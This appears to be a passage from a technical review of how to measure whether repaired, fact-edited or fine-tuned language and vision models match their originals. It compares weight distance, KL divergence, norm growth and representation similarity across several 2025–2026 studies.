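A repaired model that scores higher than the reference must differ from it on at least as many questions as the gap between their scores. The original Qwen2.5 got 49 of 64 adjective completions right. After Bolla and colleagues repaired a damaged copy and trained it on the task with LoRA, it got all 64 right in each of three runs, so 15 answers flipped from wrong to right each time. An exact restoration would have scored 49 again, with no flips.

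Someone who only wants correct adjectives can ignore the difference, but it matters if the repair is claimed to have restored the original model, for example because a researcher wants to study that model or because other software depends on its exact answers. A score above the reference's is also a reason to check the preservation set closely, since the extra training may have changed the model's behavior outside the task, as it did in the LoRA repair described earlier.

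If the reference's wrong answers are part of the fault, the repair should change them. The tester should then score the task set against the correct answers and use the reference only for the preservation set.

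## Models repaired after deliberate damage to their weights

Researchers who damage a model on purpose know exactly what changed and keep the original weights, so they can compare any repair with the original. Four preprints from 2026 report such experiments on language models, image models and models that answer questions about pictures. In many of the experiments, repair restored the model's answers without restoring its original weights, and in a few the answers didn't recover even though the weights returned most of the way to their original values.

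### A planted fault in five small models

Bolla and colleagues damaged BERT, PubMedBERT, SmolLM2, Pythia and Qwen2.5, which have between 70 million and 500 million weights. The models had to complete sentences with an adjective such as "hot" or "cold", after four worked examples and a distracting clause. The first test has 64 questions about objects that don't appear in the training questions. The second asks about the same objects, with a different sentence structure and different distractions.

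The main fault affects one matrix in each of two layers. This matrix turns the activations of the layer's hidden neurons into the layer's output, with one column per neuron. Bolla et al. picked 64 very active neurons and added multiples of a single direction, v, to their columns. They built v to favour hesitation words over the adjectives. SmolLM2's score fell from 75.0% to 2.1% on the first test and from 76.6% to zero on the second.

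Their main repair, projection, estimates v without the original weights. One version compares a layer's output at the point where the answer is due with its average output over the preceding text. It then finds the 64 columns that point most strongly along the difference and subtracts their whole component in that direction. If v has length 1 and the estimate is exact, the damage D disappears, but so does the part of the original weights W₀ that pointed the same way:

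W_repaired − W₀ = (W₀ + D) − vvᵀ(W₀ + D) − W₀ = −vvᵀW₀.

This is why the column (1, 2) in the earlier example, damaged to (4, 2), ended up as (0, 2). To restore the original 1, the repairer would have to know how much of the 4 was damage, which can't be determined from the damaged column alone. In a layer with several hundred outputs, a single direction usually holds only a small part of each column, so losing that part is often harmless.

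Bolla and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on 32 correct completions, either directly on the damaged model or after projection. For the projections below, an external language model chose the settings after trying a few candidates, although a fixed rule did about as well on SmolLM2. The figures are averages over three damaged copies. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was measured on 32 technical sentences, and KL divergence was measured on 50 factual prompts.

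| SmolLM2 | Correct, second test | Perplexity | KL from original (nats) | Relative weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.56% | 66.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Projection | 75.00% | 66.34 | 0.007 | 0.068 |
| LoRA | 75.52% | 184.29 | 2.226 | 1.013 |
| Projection, then LoRA | 89.06% | 67.99 | 0.065 | 0.159 |

LoRA and projection scored almost the same on the second test, differing by one answer out of 192. But LoRA left the loss on technical sentences about 1 nat per token higher than the original's, while projection left it almost unchanged. LoRA's test score also varied much more between damaged copies, with a standard deviation of 11.1 points compared with 1.6 for projection.

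LoRA may have moved the weights more than its weight error of 1.013 suggests. If the adapter's change is at right angles to the damage, its length is √(1.013² − 1) = 0.16 times that of the damage. The same calculation for the adapter trained after projection gives √(0.159² − 0.068²) = 0.14. The two adapters therefore seem to be about the same size, yet the KL divergence is 34 times higher without projection. This is probably because LoRA alone leaves the damage in place and has learned to counteract it only on questions about adjectives.

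Projection followed by LoRA is the best choice for someone who only wants correct adjectives. But it restores the original model less closely than projection alone, with higher weight error and KL divergence, and at least 24 of its 192 answers must differ from the original model's.

### Closer weights, worse answers

Weight error can rank repairs badly, as it did for Pythia, the smallest model. The original model scored 70.3% on the first test, and the damaged copies scored zero.

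| Repair of Pythia | Relative weight error | Correct, first test |
|---|---|---|
| Projection, direction taken from activations | 0.073 | 66.1% |
| Projection with context damping | 0.127 | 0% |
| Projection applied to every column | 0.226 | 62.0% |
| Projection, direction taken from the weights | 0.390 | 0% |
| LoRA restricted to the suspect columns | 1.160 | 39.1% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 1.395 | 0% |

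Taking the direction from the weights removed 61% of the distance to the original but recovered no correct answers. The restricted LoRA ended up further from the original than the damaged model was, but got 39% right. The weight-based method had found the right two layers, so its error must have been in the choice of direction or columns.

The results for context damping give even more reason to doubt weight error as a measure of repair. This variant weakens the subtraction for one pattern of input activations, taken from the text before the answer, to protect normal behaviour. It left only 13% of the distance but restored no correct answers, perhaps because the remaining damage responds to activations that Pythia produces all the time. Subtracting the direction from every column left 23% of the distance, yet scored only four points below the best projection. The extra error comes from changes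 to columns that were undamaged, and the answers evidently don't depend much on the part removed from them.

Models with fairly similar weight errors can also have very different KL divergences. After projection and LoRA, Pythia had a weight error of 0.253 and a KL divergence of 4.835 nats, while SmolLM2 had a weight error of 0.159 and a divergence of only 0.065 nats.

For BERT, weight error was a better guide to repair quality than the first test, which is almost useless for ranking repairs because BERT's damage shows up almost entirely on the second. A black-box search, which tries out settings and keeps those that do best on practice questions, produced a repair that scored 64.6% on the first test and 34.9% on the second, with a weight error of 0.700. The projection chosen by the language model scored 63.0% and 50.0%, with a weight error of 0.271. Anyone with only the first test would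 have picked the worse repair. However, weight error agrees only loosely with the second test. Projection on every column had an even lower error, 0.216, but scored 45.3% on that test.

### Eight rows of noise in a 27B model

Fan and colleagues used a cruder fault, the eight rows of noise described earlier, in one matrix in layer 30 of 64. The undamaged model located the noise by comparing the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than 162 in any other. The model then wrote code that clipped every weight in the damaged matrix to at most 15 times the median. The code also clipped 19 healthy matrices in the same way, all in layers 0 to 10, where the model had first looked for the fault.

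The repair raised accuracy on 200 mathematics problems from zero to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. It raised accuracy on six sets of image questions from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with about 85% for the original. Neither the damaged nor the repaired copy had further training, and the repairer had tested its edits only on text.

The original weights did not come back. A typical weight in the matrix is about 0.011 in size, the noise was 200 times larger, and the clipping limit was 0.108. About 96% of the noise values exceed that limit, so nearly every weight in the eight rows became either 0.108 or −0.108, with a sign left over from the noise. Fan and colleagues report that the repaired values are uncorrelated with the originals. If the original weights in these rows were of typical size for the matrix, their distances work out as follows:

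| Eight damaged rows | Root mean square difference per weight | Relative weight error |
|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 2.2 | 1 |
| After repair | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| If set to zero | 0.011 | 0.005 |

Setting the rows to zero would have brought them about ten times closer to the originals than the repair did. The 95% fall in distance shows only that the noise became smaller, not that the repair recovered any of the lost numbers.

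The model can probably tolerate wrong values in these rows, provided they aren't enormous. In the earlier trial with noise only 20 times the normal spread, the copy scored 70.8% and the original 69.8%, even though the noisy rows were about twice as far from the original weights as the repaired rows are. That tolerance would explain why clipping worked so well without restoring the original values, although the trial was small.

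In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) added similar noise to image classifiers. A simple script that sets unusually large rows to zero recovered 94% to 100% of the lost score. They caution that their models are too different from Fan and colleagues' to show that a script would match that repair, and they suggest running the comparison.

Most of the shortfall on mathematics came from the repair itself. Clipping only the damaged matrix gave 55.0%, close to the original's 58.5%. Clipping the 19 healthy matrices as well lowered the score by 22 points, even though the whole repair changed only 0.013% of the weights in the 20 matrices. These clips would probably barely affect relative weight error, because the noise makes the denominator so large. Testing on a preservation set would have been more likely to detect them.

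Fan and colleagues report one repair session at each of four model sizes. The three smaller models, with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters, left their damaged copies at zero. Nothing blocked file access, so code in any session could have read the original weights from disk, but none of the 27B model's code did.

### The choice of denominator

The difference between the repaired rows and the original rows is 0.05 when divided by the size of the damage, which makes the repair look excellent. Divided by the size of the original rows, the same difference is about 10, which looks terrible. Both calculations are correct, because the repair removed most of the damage but left an error much larger than the original rows.

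The denominator also affects comparisons within Bolla and colleagues' paper. For the fault described above, ordinary LoRA had errors between 1.01 and 1.40. They also planted a compound fault, which corrupted an attention head, enlarged two whole matrices and added a smaller fault like the first. LoRA's error was then 1.000 for all five models, yet it still changed the weights enough to raise average accuracy on the first test from 24.9% to 63.4%. An adapter at right angles to the damage can be up to 3% of its length and still give an error that rounds to 1.000.

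Similarly, the projection chosen for BERT had an error of 0.271 after the first fault, and the combined repair had an error of 0.015 after the compound fault. The corresponding scores on the first test were 63.0% and 65.1%. The 18-fold difference in error partly reflects the larger damage, but the ratio alone doesn't show how much. Reports should give the absolute distance and the size of both the damage and the original matrix, so that readers can calculate the distance relative to either.

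Weight error can fall without the model's test score improving, even when the denominator is held fixed. In Qwen2.5, repairing the attention head and the enlarged matrices left a weight error of 0.235, and the model scored 81.8% on the first test. Adding the third part of the repair cut the error to 0.047, but the model answered two fewer of the 192 questions correctly.

### Two studies of vision models

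*Weight Space Programming for Vision Language Model Repair* applies the strictest test of restoration by counting how many damaged weights return to exactly their original values. The experiments rescaled rows, added sparse noise and reversed signs in the weights of two small models that answer questions about pictures. A coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then tried to repair the damage without seeing the original weights.

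In one of the models, SmolVLM, the agent restored all 1.77 million rescaled weights to their exact original values in all six sessions. This was possible because the original weights need only 16 bits each but the files store them in 32, so the last 16 bits of every undamaged weight are zero. Multiplying a row by a factor such as 1.4 in 32-bit arithmetic makes some of those bits nonzero. The agent noticed which weights had nonzero bits there, looked for a factor whose removal would return them to zero, and divided the weights by it.

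Changing the extra digits gave these results for SmolVLM, starting from 38.5% correct. The clean models scored 83.3%.

| Extra digits in the damaged weights | Correct after repair | Damaged weights restored exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Left as the damage produced them | 83.9% | 98.4% |
| Replaced with random digits | 79.7% | 0.0% |
| Rounded away | 38.8% | 0.0% |

With random digits, the agent could see where the damage was but could not calculate the exact correction. It still recovered most of the accuracy while restoring at most two weights per session. Accuracy therefore depended mainly on finding the damage, while exact restoration depended on knowing the original size of the damage.

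The rounded copies gave the same answer to every test question as the unrounded ones, and rounding changed each weight by at most 0.4%. Two damaged models can therefore have almost identical weights and give the same test answers, yet one can be much easier to repair because the last few digits of its weights contain a clue. Neither the distance between their weights nor the distance between their outputs would reveal that clue.

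Rounded weights keep a fainter trace of rescaling. Multiplying whole numbers by 1.4 and rounding never gives 2, 5 or 9, and rescaled rows have similar gaps in their values. On six more SmolVLM copies, a one-sentence hint to look for such patterns raised the agent's average gain from zero to 19.7 points. The agent's edits removed 84% of the distance between the damaged matrix and the clean one. Retraining that matrix with Adam, a common gradient method, gained 36.5 points but removed none of the distance.

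Retraining probably gained more because it could also compensate for faults elsewhere in the model, which the hinted agent left alone. Some of the gain may also come from ordinary learning, since the same training raised the accuracy of undamaged copies by an average of 4.7 points. The paper recommends retraining when accuracy is the only goal, which seems right, though a buyer who was promised the original model could reasonably object.

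Li and colleagues judged repairs by outputs instead. They planted faults in four models that classify images, label regions or detect objects. The faults were of the kinds that arise when someone moves a model to a new system, such as flipped filters, a wrong colour order or inverted brightness. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had to repair the faults by editing the weights. In the first round it knew that something was wrong, but after that it had to decide for itself. They counted a repair as successful if it recovered at least 80% of the lost score. The agent succeeded on 123 of 162 faulty models and edited none of the 21 healthy ones.

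Weight distance would be the wrong measure for some of these repairs. Suppose a new camera program inverts the brightness of each pixel, so that 0.2 arrives as 0.8. A first-layer weight of 3 should contribute 0.6 to the next layer, but now contributes 2.4. Changing the weight to −3 and adding a constant of 3 fixes this, since −2.4 + 3 = 0.6. The fault was in the input, so the weights were at zero distance from the reference before the repair. A perfect repair increases that distance, and relative weight error can't be calculated because its denominator, the distance before the repair, is zero.

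Under Li and colleagues' output score, a model can count as repaired while it still has a fault. They gave some models both inverted images and a matrix stored in the wrong order. On one classifier, undoing the inversion alone recovered between 92% and 97% of the lost score, so the repair counted as successful even though the matrix was still scrambled. Comparing that matrix with the original would have exposed the problem. The agent's written diagnosis also helped. A repair followed in 115 of the 124 runs with a correct diagnosis and in none of the 13 with a wrong one.

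### Planted faults and ordinary failures

These experiments give good evidence that a repaired model can be close to the reference by one measure and far from it by another, since one clear case is enough to show this. They are much weaker evidence of how often it happens, because the tests were small and random variation between damaged copies was often large. Bolla and colleagues used 64 questions per test, and each picture test had between 24 and 96.

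Bolla and colleagues also don't report any measure of representation similarity, so we can't tell from their results whether projection restored the activations inside the damaged layers, or whether LoRA reached correct answers through different activations.

Their paper contradicts itself about Qwen2.5. It states twice that complete raw records exist for all five models, but lists as a limitation that Qwen's results for LoRA and other methods without a language-model editor lack the records required for inclusion. The comparison of Qwen repairs at the start of this report depends on one of those results, so the Qwen figures deserve less confidence. The conclusion still stands because SmolLM2 shows the same pattern and its results don't have this problem.

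The larger doubt is whether planted faults resemble the ones that people need to repair. Bolla et al. placed their first fault in a single direction, which is the kind of fault projection is designed to remove. They also damaged four of the models by fine-tuning them on unrelated material, training them at too high a learning rate, and training them on wrong answers. Scripted edits to the weights' main directions and scale then left average accuracy within 0.6 points of the damaged models'. LoRA raised it to between 72% and 77%, compared with 72% for the original models.

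## Models with edited facts

When someone edits a fact in a model, the unedited model is the reference for everything except that fact. Methods such as ROME and MEMIT change only a few weight matrices, so a single edit looks small. But many edits in a row can ruin a model, and the size of the weight change only partly predicts the damage.

### How an edit changes one matrix

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block whose last matrix acts somewhat like a memory. The matrix maps one list of activations, called the key, to another, called the value. The layer adds the value to the activations it passes to later layers.

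Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, describe an edit as two steps. Suppose the editor wants the model to complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore". The key is the input to the matrix to be edited at the last token of "Malaysia". Gradient descent first adjusts the matrix's output at that token, without changing any weights, until the model answers "Singapore". The adjusted output is the desired value. A formula then changes the matrix so that it maps the key to that value.

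Changing one matrix can be enough to edit a fact because later layers use its output. ROME edits a single layer, while MEMIT spreads its edits over several, such as layers 4 to 8 of Llama3-8B.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the simplest version of the formula:

W′ = W + (v_new − v_old)kᵀ / ‖k‖²,

where k is the key and v_old = Wk. The change is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one.

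For example, let W be the 2 × 2 identity matrix and k = (2, 1), so the old value is also (2, 1). If the new value is (2, 6), the difference is (0, 5) and ‖k‖² is 5. The formula adds (2, 1) to the second row of W, which gives W′ the rows (1, 0) and (2, 2), and W′ maps (2, 1) to (2, 6). The edit also changes the output for every other key that is not at right angles to k. The key (1, 0) now returns (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), while (1, −2), which is at right angles to k, still returns (1, −2).

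ROME limits this by taking account of the keys that ordinary text produces. It computes C, the average of kkᵀ over those keys, and uses

W′ = W + (v_new − v_old)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Suppose C = diag(4, 1), so ordinary keys are larger along the first axis. The formula now adds (1.25, 2.5) to the second row instead of (2, 1). This edit changes the weights more, by 2.80 instead of 2.24, but it has smaller side effects, since the average squared change in the matrix's output on ordinary keys is 12.5 instead of 17.

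### Equal distances and sudden collapse

The direction of a weight change matters in real models too. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted the singular directions of Llama3-8B's feed-forward matrices into ten groups, each with an equal share of the sum of the singular values. They added random changes of the same Frobenius norm to one group at a time. Changing the directions with the largest singular values sharply lowered scores on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, while changing those with the smallest had little or no effect.

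Part of this contrast may come from the design. A group with large singular values contains fewer directions, so the same total change is more concentrated there. Either way, two changes that moved the weights the same distance did very different amounts of harm.

In a long series of edits, a single edit can do most of the damage. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, used ROME to make up to 1,000 edits to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At first almost every edit succeeded, though the model slowly lost earlier edits and got worse at other tasks. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits, a single edit made the model lose nearly all the earlier edits and left it unable to do the other tasks. New edits soon stopped working too.

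On average, these disabling edits moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as normal edits did, so checking the size of each update would have caught them. That check would have missed the gradual decline, because edits of normal size contributed to it.

### Norm growth over thousands of edits

Later work traced much of the collapse to growth in the edited matrix's norm. For the simplest update, Liu and colleagues show that

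‖W′‖² = ‖W‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

In the example above, this gives 2 + (40 − 5)/5 = 9. The norm grows whenever the new value is longer than the old one. They also found that as the matrix grows, gradient descent tends to produce longer new values, which make the matrix grow further, so the growth is roughly exponential.

Gupta and colleagues measured how much the norms of the edited matrices grew in Llama3-8B over 10,000 edits, made in batches of 100. The norms rose to more than ten times their original values with MEMIT and about doubled with AlphaEdit, a variant that restricts each change to directions in which ordinary keys have almost no component.

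A matrix can change completely and keep the same norm, so the change in norm gives only a lower bound on the distance between the original and edited matrices. If the norm rises tenfold, the matrix has moved by at least nine times its original norm.

Zhang and colleagues recorded even faster growth in layer 3 of GPT-J. They also tested their method, REVIVE, which removes the parts of each update that affect the matrix's dominant singular directions.

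| Edits | Norm, MEMIT | Sum of absolute weights, MEMIT | Norm, MEMIT with REVIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105.51 | 688,000 | 105.51 |
| 2,000 | 5,590.36 | 1,370,000 | 153.57 |
| 10,000 | 20,946.66 | 3,920,000 | 163.47 |

With MEMIT alone, the norm grew about 199-fold, but the sum of absolute weights grew less than sixfold. If every weight had grown by the same factor, both measures would have grown by that factor too, so a small share of the weights must account for most of the rise in the norm. The average size of a weight would have badly understated the change.

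### Norms and accuracy

Within one method and model, a sharp rise in the weight norm is a useful sign of damage. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, tested a version of MEMIT that also protects earlier edits. The edited model's weight norm rose sharply at around 6,000 edits, just as its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of sentences fell sharply.

They also designed an update that aims to give the same result as making all the edits together. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B, layer 4's norm rose from 170 to 212 and layer 8's from 191 to 214. Accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5% on MMLU and from 83.0% to 81.5% on sentiment. Norms and damage both tend to increase with the number of edits, though, so they would be correlated even if norm growth did no harm.

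A measure of distance from the original weights can also show damage late. When Zhang and colleagues made 2,000 MEMIT edits to Llama3-8B, GLUE scores began to fall rapidly after about 1,000 edits, but the cosine similarity between the dominant parts of the original and edited weight matrices dropped sharply only after about 1,500.

There is also no single amount of norm growth that is safe for every method. AlphaEdit only about doubled the norms in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests on the same model, also in batches of 100, the edited model's GLUE performance collapsed completely after 8,000 edits.

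In *BetaEdit*, Liu, Liu and Li (2026) suggest why AlphaEdit protects less than it should in theory. Its updates are meant to leave the matrix's output on protected keys unchanged, but those keys use every direction at least slightly, so AlphaEdit has to treat the least-used ones as unused. Each edit therefore changes the protected outputs a little, and the changes accumulate. Over 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, they were often larger than MEMIT's.

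### Limiting the growth

If norm growth causes the damage, limiting it should prevent the damage. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty on ‖W′ − W‖² to MEMIT's objective. After 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B, an overall score covering edit success, paraphrases and neighbouring facts was 71.9 with the penalty and 50.1 without it. On Llama2-7B, the penalty also accounted for most of the improvement on other tasks.

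On Llama3-8B, however, the penalty was not enough to maintain performance on other tasks. The model's text also remained repetitive. Its generation entropy, which falls when phrases recur, was 367 with the penalty and 373 without it. Gupta and colleagues also had to stop the gradient descent earlier. The unedited model assigned an average probability of 49% to facts it knew, while MEMIT raised the probability of edited facts to 77%. Stopping as soon as the new answer became the most likely lowered that probability to 41%. With both the penalty and early stopping, entropy rose to 524 and the model kept its performance on other tasks through 10,000 edits.

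In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues instead rescale every new value to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model. In the two-dimensional example, shortening (2, 6) to the old value's length would leave the matrix's norm unchanged, but its weights would still move by 0.77. Rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse on Llama3-8B from 400 edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit collapsed after 4,000 edits without rescaling but lasted through nearly 21,000 with it. This is fairly strong evidence that the feedback contributes to collapse, but MEMIT's eventual failure suggests that it isn't the only cause.

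With REVIVE, edited Llama3-8B models kept an average of 86% of their GLUE performance after 10,000 edits, while with MEMIT alone performance was near zero after 3,000. But REVIVE restricts the direction of each update and slows norm growth only as a side effect, so these results can't show whether direction or norm growth matters more.

In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues tried to make every update smaller by strengthening the penalty, adding protection for random keys, or deleting the smallest entries of each update. All three methods reduced the total weight change somewhat, but fewer edits succeeded.

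### Activations after editing

Editing can make a layer's output dominate the activations that later layers receive. In unedited Llama3-8B, the feed-forward output of layer 8 made up about 1% of the total size of all the layers' outputs. Gupta and colleagues found that after 10,000 edits, its share was 7% with AlphaEdit and almost 40% with MEMIT. Together, the layers that MEMIT edited made up 85%. This gives the new facts more influence on the answer, but leaves less room for information from the rest of the model.

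Activations in later layers can shrink even though the edited weights have grown. In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) edited layer 17 of GPT2-XL with ROME and ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through the model. The activations between layers kept their usual size up to layer 17 and then shrank. After 2,000 edits, those at layer 40 were roughly half their original size.

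They also tested whether the activations had moved to a different region. For each pair of layers in the unedited model, they trained a linear classifier to tell which of the two an activation came from. These classifiers were almost perfect on new activations from the unedited model. On activations from the edited model, the classifiers began to fail immediately after the edited layer. After 2,000 edits, they often assigned activations to the wrong layer.

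As with the decoders fitted to linear networks earlier, these failures don't show that the activations have lost information, because shrinking alone could move the activations across a fixed boundary. The test also doesn't measure how much of the edited model's drop in accuracy comes from the shift.

### Success on the edited prompt

A common test of an edit, used with the CounterFact dataset, checks whether the new answer has become more likely than the old one. A broken model passes about half the time by chance. Liu and colleagues' *Norm Anchors* reports that after MEMIT made all 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, 51% of the edits still counted as successful. Specificity, the share of neighbouring facts whose correct answer remains more likely than the edited one, was 49%. Both scores are what guessing would produce, though someone unfamiliar with the test might think the model half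 works.

A stricter test requires the right answer to be the model's most likely one. Liu and colleagues used it after making 10,000 edits to Qwen3-4B with BetaEdit. The model answered 78.5% of the edited prompts correctly and still scored 59.2 on MMLU, compared with 10 for versions that had collapsed. But its accuracy on unrelated facts in CounterFact fell from 14.0% to 3.8%. Neither the edited prompts nor MMLU revealed that loss, which is a good reason to include neighbouring facts in the preservation set.

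An edited model may fail to give even the new fact when the prompt is reworded. In the batch-equivalent edits to Qwen3-8B, success after 1,000 edits was 98.8% on the edited prompts and 54.4% on paraphrases. Changing the prompt's format can lower success further. Gupta and colleagues edited facts in the form of questions, such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", then asked the model to complete "The architect of Villa Kampen is". It failed in about 70% of the cases where the original edit had succeeded.

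The method gives little reason to expect related facts to change. Gradient descent chooses a value that makes the model output "Singapore" after one prompt, perhaps with varied text in front of it. That objective doesn't require the model to change its answer about where Malaysia's parliament meets. A tester has to write questions about related facts separately, or use a benchmark like MQuAKE, whose questions require several steps of reasoning from edited facts.

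Long answers raise a similar problem. The objective covers only the new answer, so the model could name Singapore as the capital and then describe Kuala Lumpur. Repetition scores wouldn't detect this contradiction, though they do detect cruder failures. Zhang and colleagues found that after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits, GPT-J still preferred the new answer on 87% of paraphrased prompts, but its generation entropy had fallen from 622 to 544, meaning that its longer text had become more repetitive.

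The standard tests also rarely cover a common practical task, correcting several facts about the same person or place. CounterFact and similar datasets mostly give each edit a different subject, so the keys overlap little. In *BetaEdit*, Liu and colleagues created more overlap by placing edits at the last token of the prompt, often a common word such as "is". After 300 edits to Llama3-8B, success was 54.7%, compared with 96.8% when they edited at the subject. Corrections that share a subject may interfere in the same way, so whoever makes them should retest the earlier ones after each new edit.

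## Fine-tuned and pruned models

Fine-tuning a model to do something new often makes it worse at other things, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. If some distance from the starting model predicted this forgetting, a tester could spot side effects without checking every old ability. KL divergence looks like the best candidate so far, but the evidence for it is much stronger in a small image classifier than in language models.

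### Forgetting under two training methods

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a model learns to imitate answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning (RL), it generates its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The RL runs used GRPO, which samples several answers to each question and compares their rewards. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model was not penalized for drifting from its starting point.

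They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They measured forgetting as the fall in its scores on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot model with 7 billion parameters, to pick up a can in simulation, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. A badly chosen learning rate can make either method look worse than it is, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached.

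With RL, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as the new skill improved. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks but lost much more of the old abilities, especially after training on mathematics. SFT on chemistry gave the same trade-off whether the model had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

### Where the 0.96 comes from

To compare possible predictors of forgetting, Shenfeld and colleagues needed far more runs than were practical with language models, so they used a three-layer network trained on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. For a digit, any label with the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. This gave about 500 results per training method, including checkpoints saved during training.

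The task has many perfect solutions at different distances from the starting model. Suppose the starting model gives each even label a probability of 0.2 when shown a 4. One version of SFT trained the network to label every even digit "0". If the network then gives 0.96 to "0" and 0.01 to each of the other even labels, its answer is still correct, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 2.08 nats. RL rewards all five labels equally, so its reward does not favor this change.

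For each predictor, they fitted a quadratic curve to the amount of forgetting and calculated R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains:

| Change from the starting model | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, starting model first ("forward") | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned model first ("reverse") | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
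| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm (largest singular value) | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values (L1) | 0.34 |
| Activation change, Euclidean (L2) | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute values (L1) | 0.52 |

All these figures come from the small network. The output distances use digit images, which come from the new task. The Fisher weighting did much worse than KL divergence, even though it used inputs from the old task and KL divergence did not.

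Another possible measure is the share of weights that changed, but this depends on the number format. RL updates looked sparse when the weights were stored in a 16-bit format because many changes were too small to register. With 32-bit weights, the models performed identically but the updates were no longer sparse.

Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence while keeping the training method fixed, which is better evidence than a correlation. They calculated the correct labels closest to the starting model's own probabilities, and a network trained on them with SFT forgot less than one trained with RL. SFT on labels from an RL-trained network matched RL's trade-off, so the solution training reached seems to matter more than the method.

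The small network may make KL divergence look like a better measure than it is, though. Digits and clothing share the same ten outputs, so training that puts almost all the probability on "0" and "1" could also suppress the other eight labels for clothing. A language model's old and new tasks may be less closely connected.

### KL divergence in language models

For the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in their estimates of KL divergence and accuracy, which is plausible but hard to confirm. They give no such figures for weight or activation changes in language models, so the ranking in the table may not hold for those models.

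Later results are mixed. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After training on the KUP dataset, larger divergences went with more forgetting in both models. After training on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, divergence and forgetting were often negatively correlated. Each correlation used only six models and would have to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so this is weak evidence either way.

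*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well. Under evolution strategies, accuracy on an old task fell as KL divergence rose, while under GRPO accuracy stayed stable over a wider range of divergences. The same KL divergence can therefore accompany different amounts of forgetting, depending on the training method.

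There is stronger evidence for the advantage of RL itself. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found that RL caused less forgetting than SFT in Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty on KL divergence made little difference, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. They conclude that the benefit comes from training on the model's own current answers. SFT also caused substantially less forgetting when the model regenerated the training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

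Measuring KL divergence on the old tasks instead gives a bound on how much their scores can change. If a task's score lies between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average score can't change by more than √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over whole answers. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a bound of this kind, and notes that keeping KL small on the new task protects the old one only if their inputs are similar enough.

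The guarantee is loose for long answers. A divergence of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over 200 tokens, which still allows the score to fall by up to 32 percentage points. The guarantee also requires inputs from the old tasks, and a preservation set can supply only some of them.

### Activations after fine-tuning

In the small network, activation distance predicted forgetting poorly because the same distance went with different amounts of forgetting under SFT and RL.

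In language models, however, representation similarity to the starting model differed clearly between RL and SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues ran random Wikipedia paragraphs through models that had reached similar scores on the new task. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. It was 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT.

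These results are compatible because the table doesn't include CKNNA, and separating two groups of models is easier than predicting how much each model forgot. A fair test would compare how well CKNNA and KL divergence predict forgetting across the same language models.

*PRISM* (2026) also found little representational change under RL. In three language models, linear CKA between each model before and after RL was above 0.998 at every layer. But this is weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because the test averaged activations over tokens and used only 200 prompts, few enough to inflate CKA.

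### Which attention heads survive

Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, compared RL and SFT versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after fine-tuning on science questions. The RL model had kept more of its old abilities, even though its outputs had a larger KL divergence from the original's. They looked for a better explanation in the attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information from one token to another.

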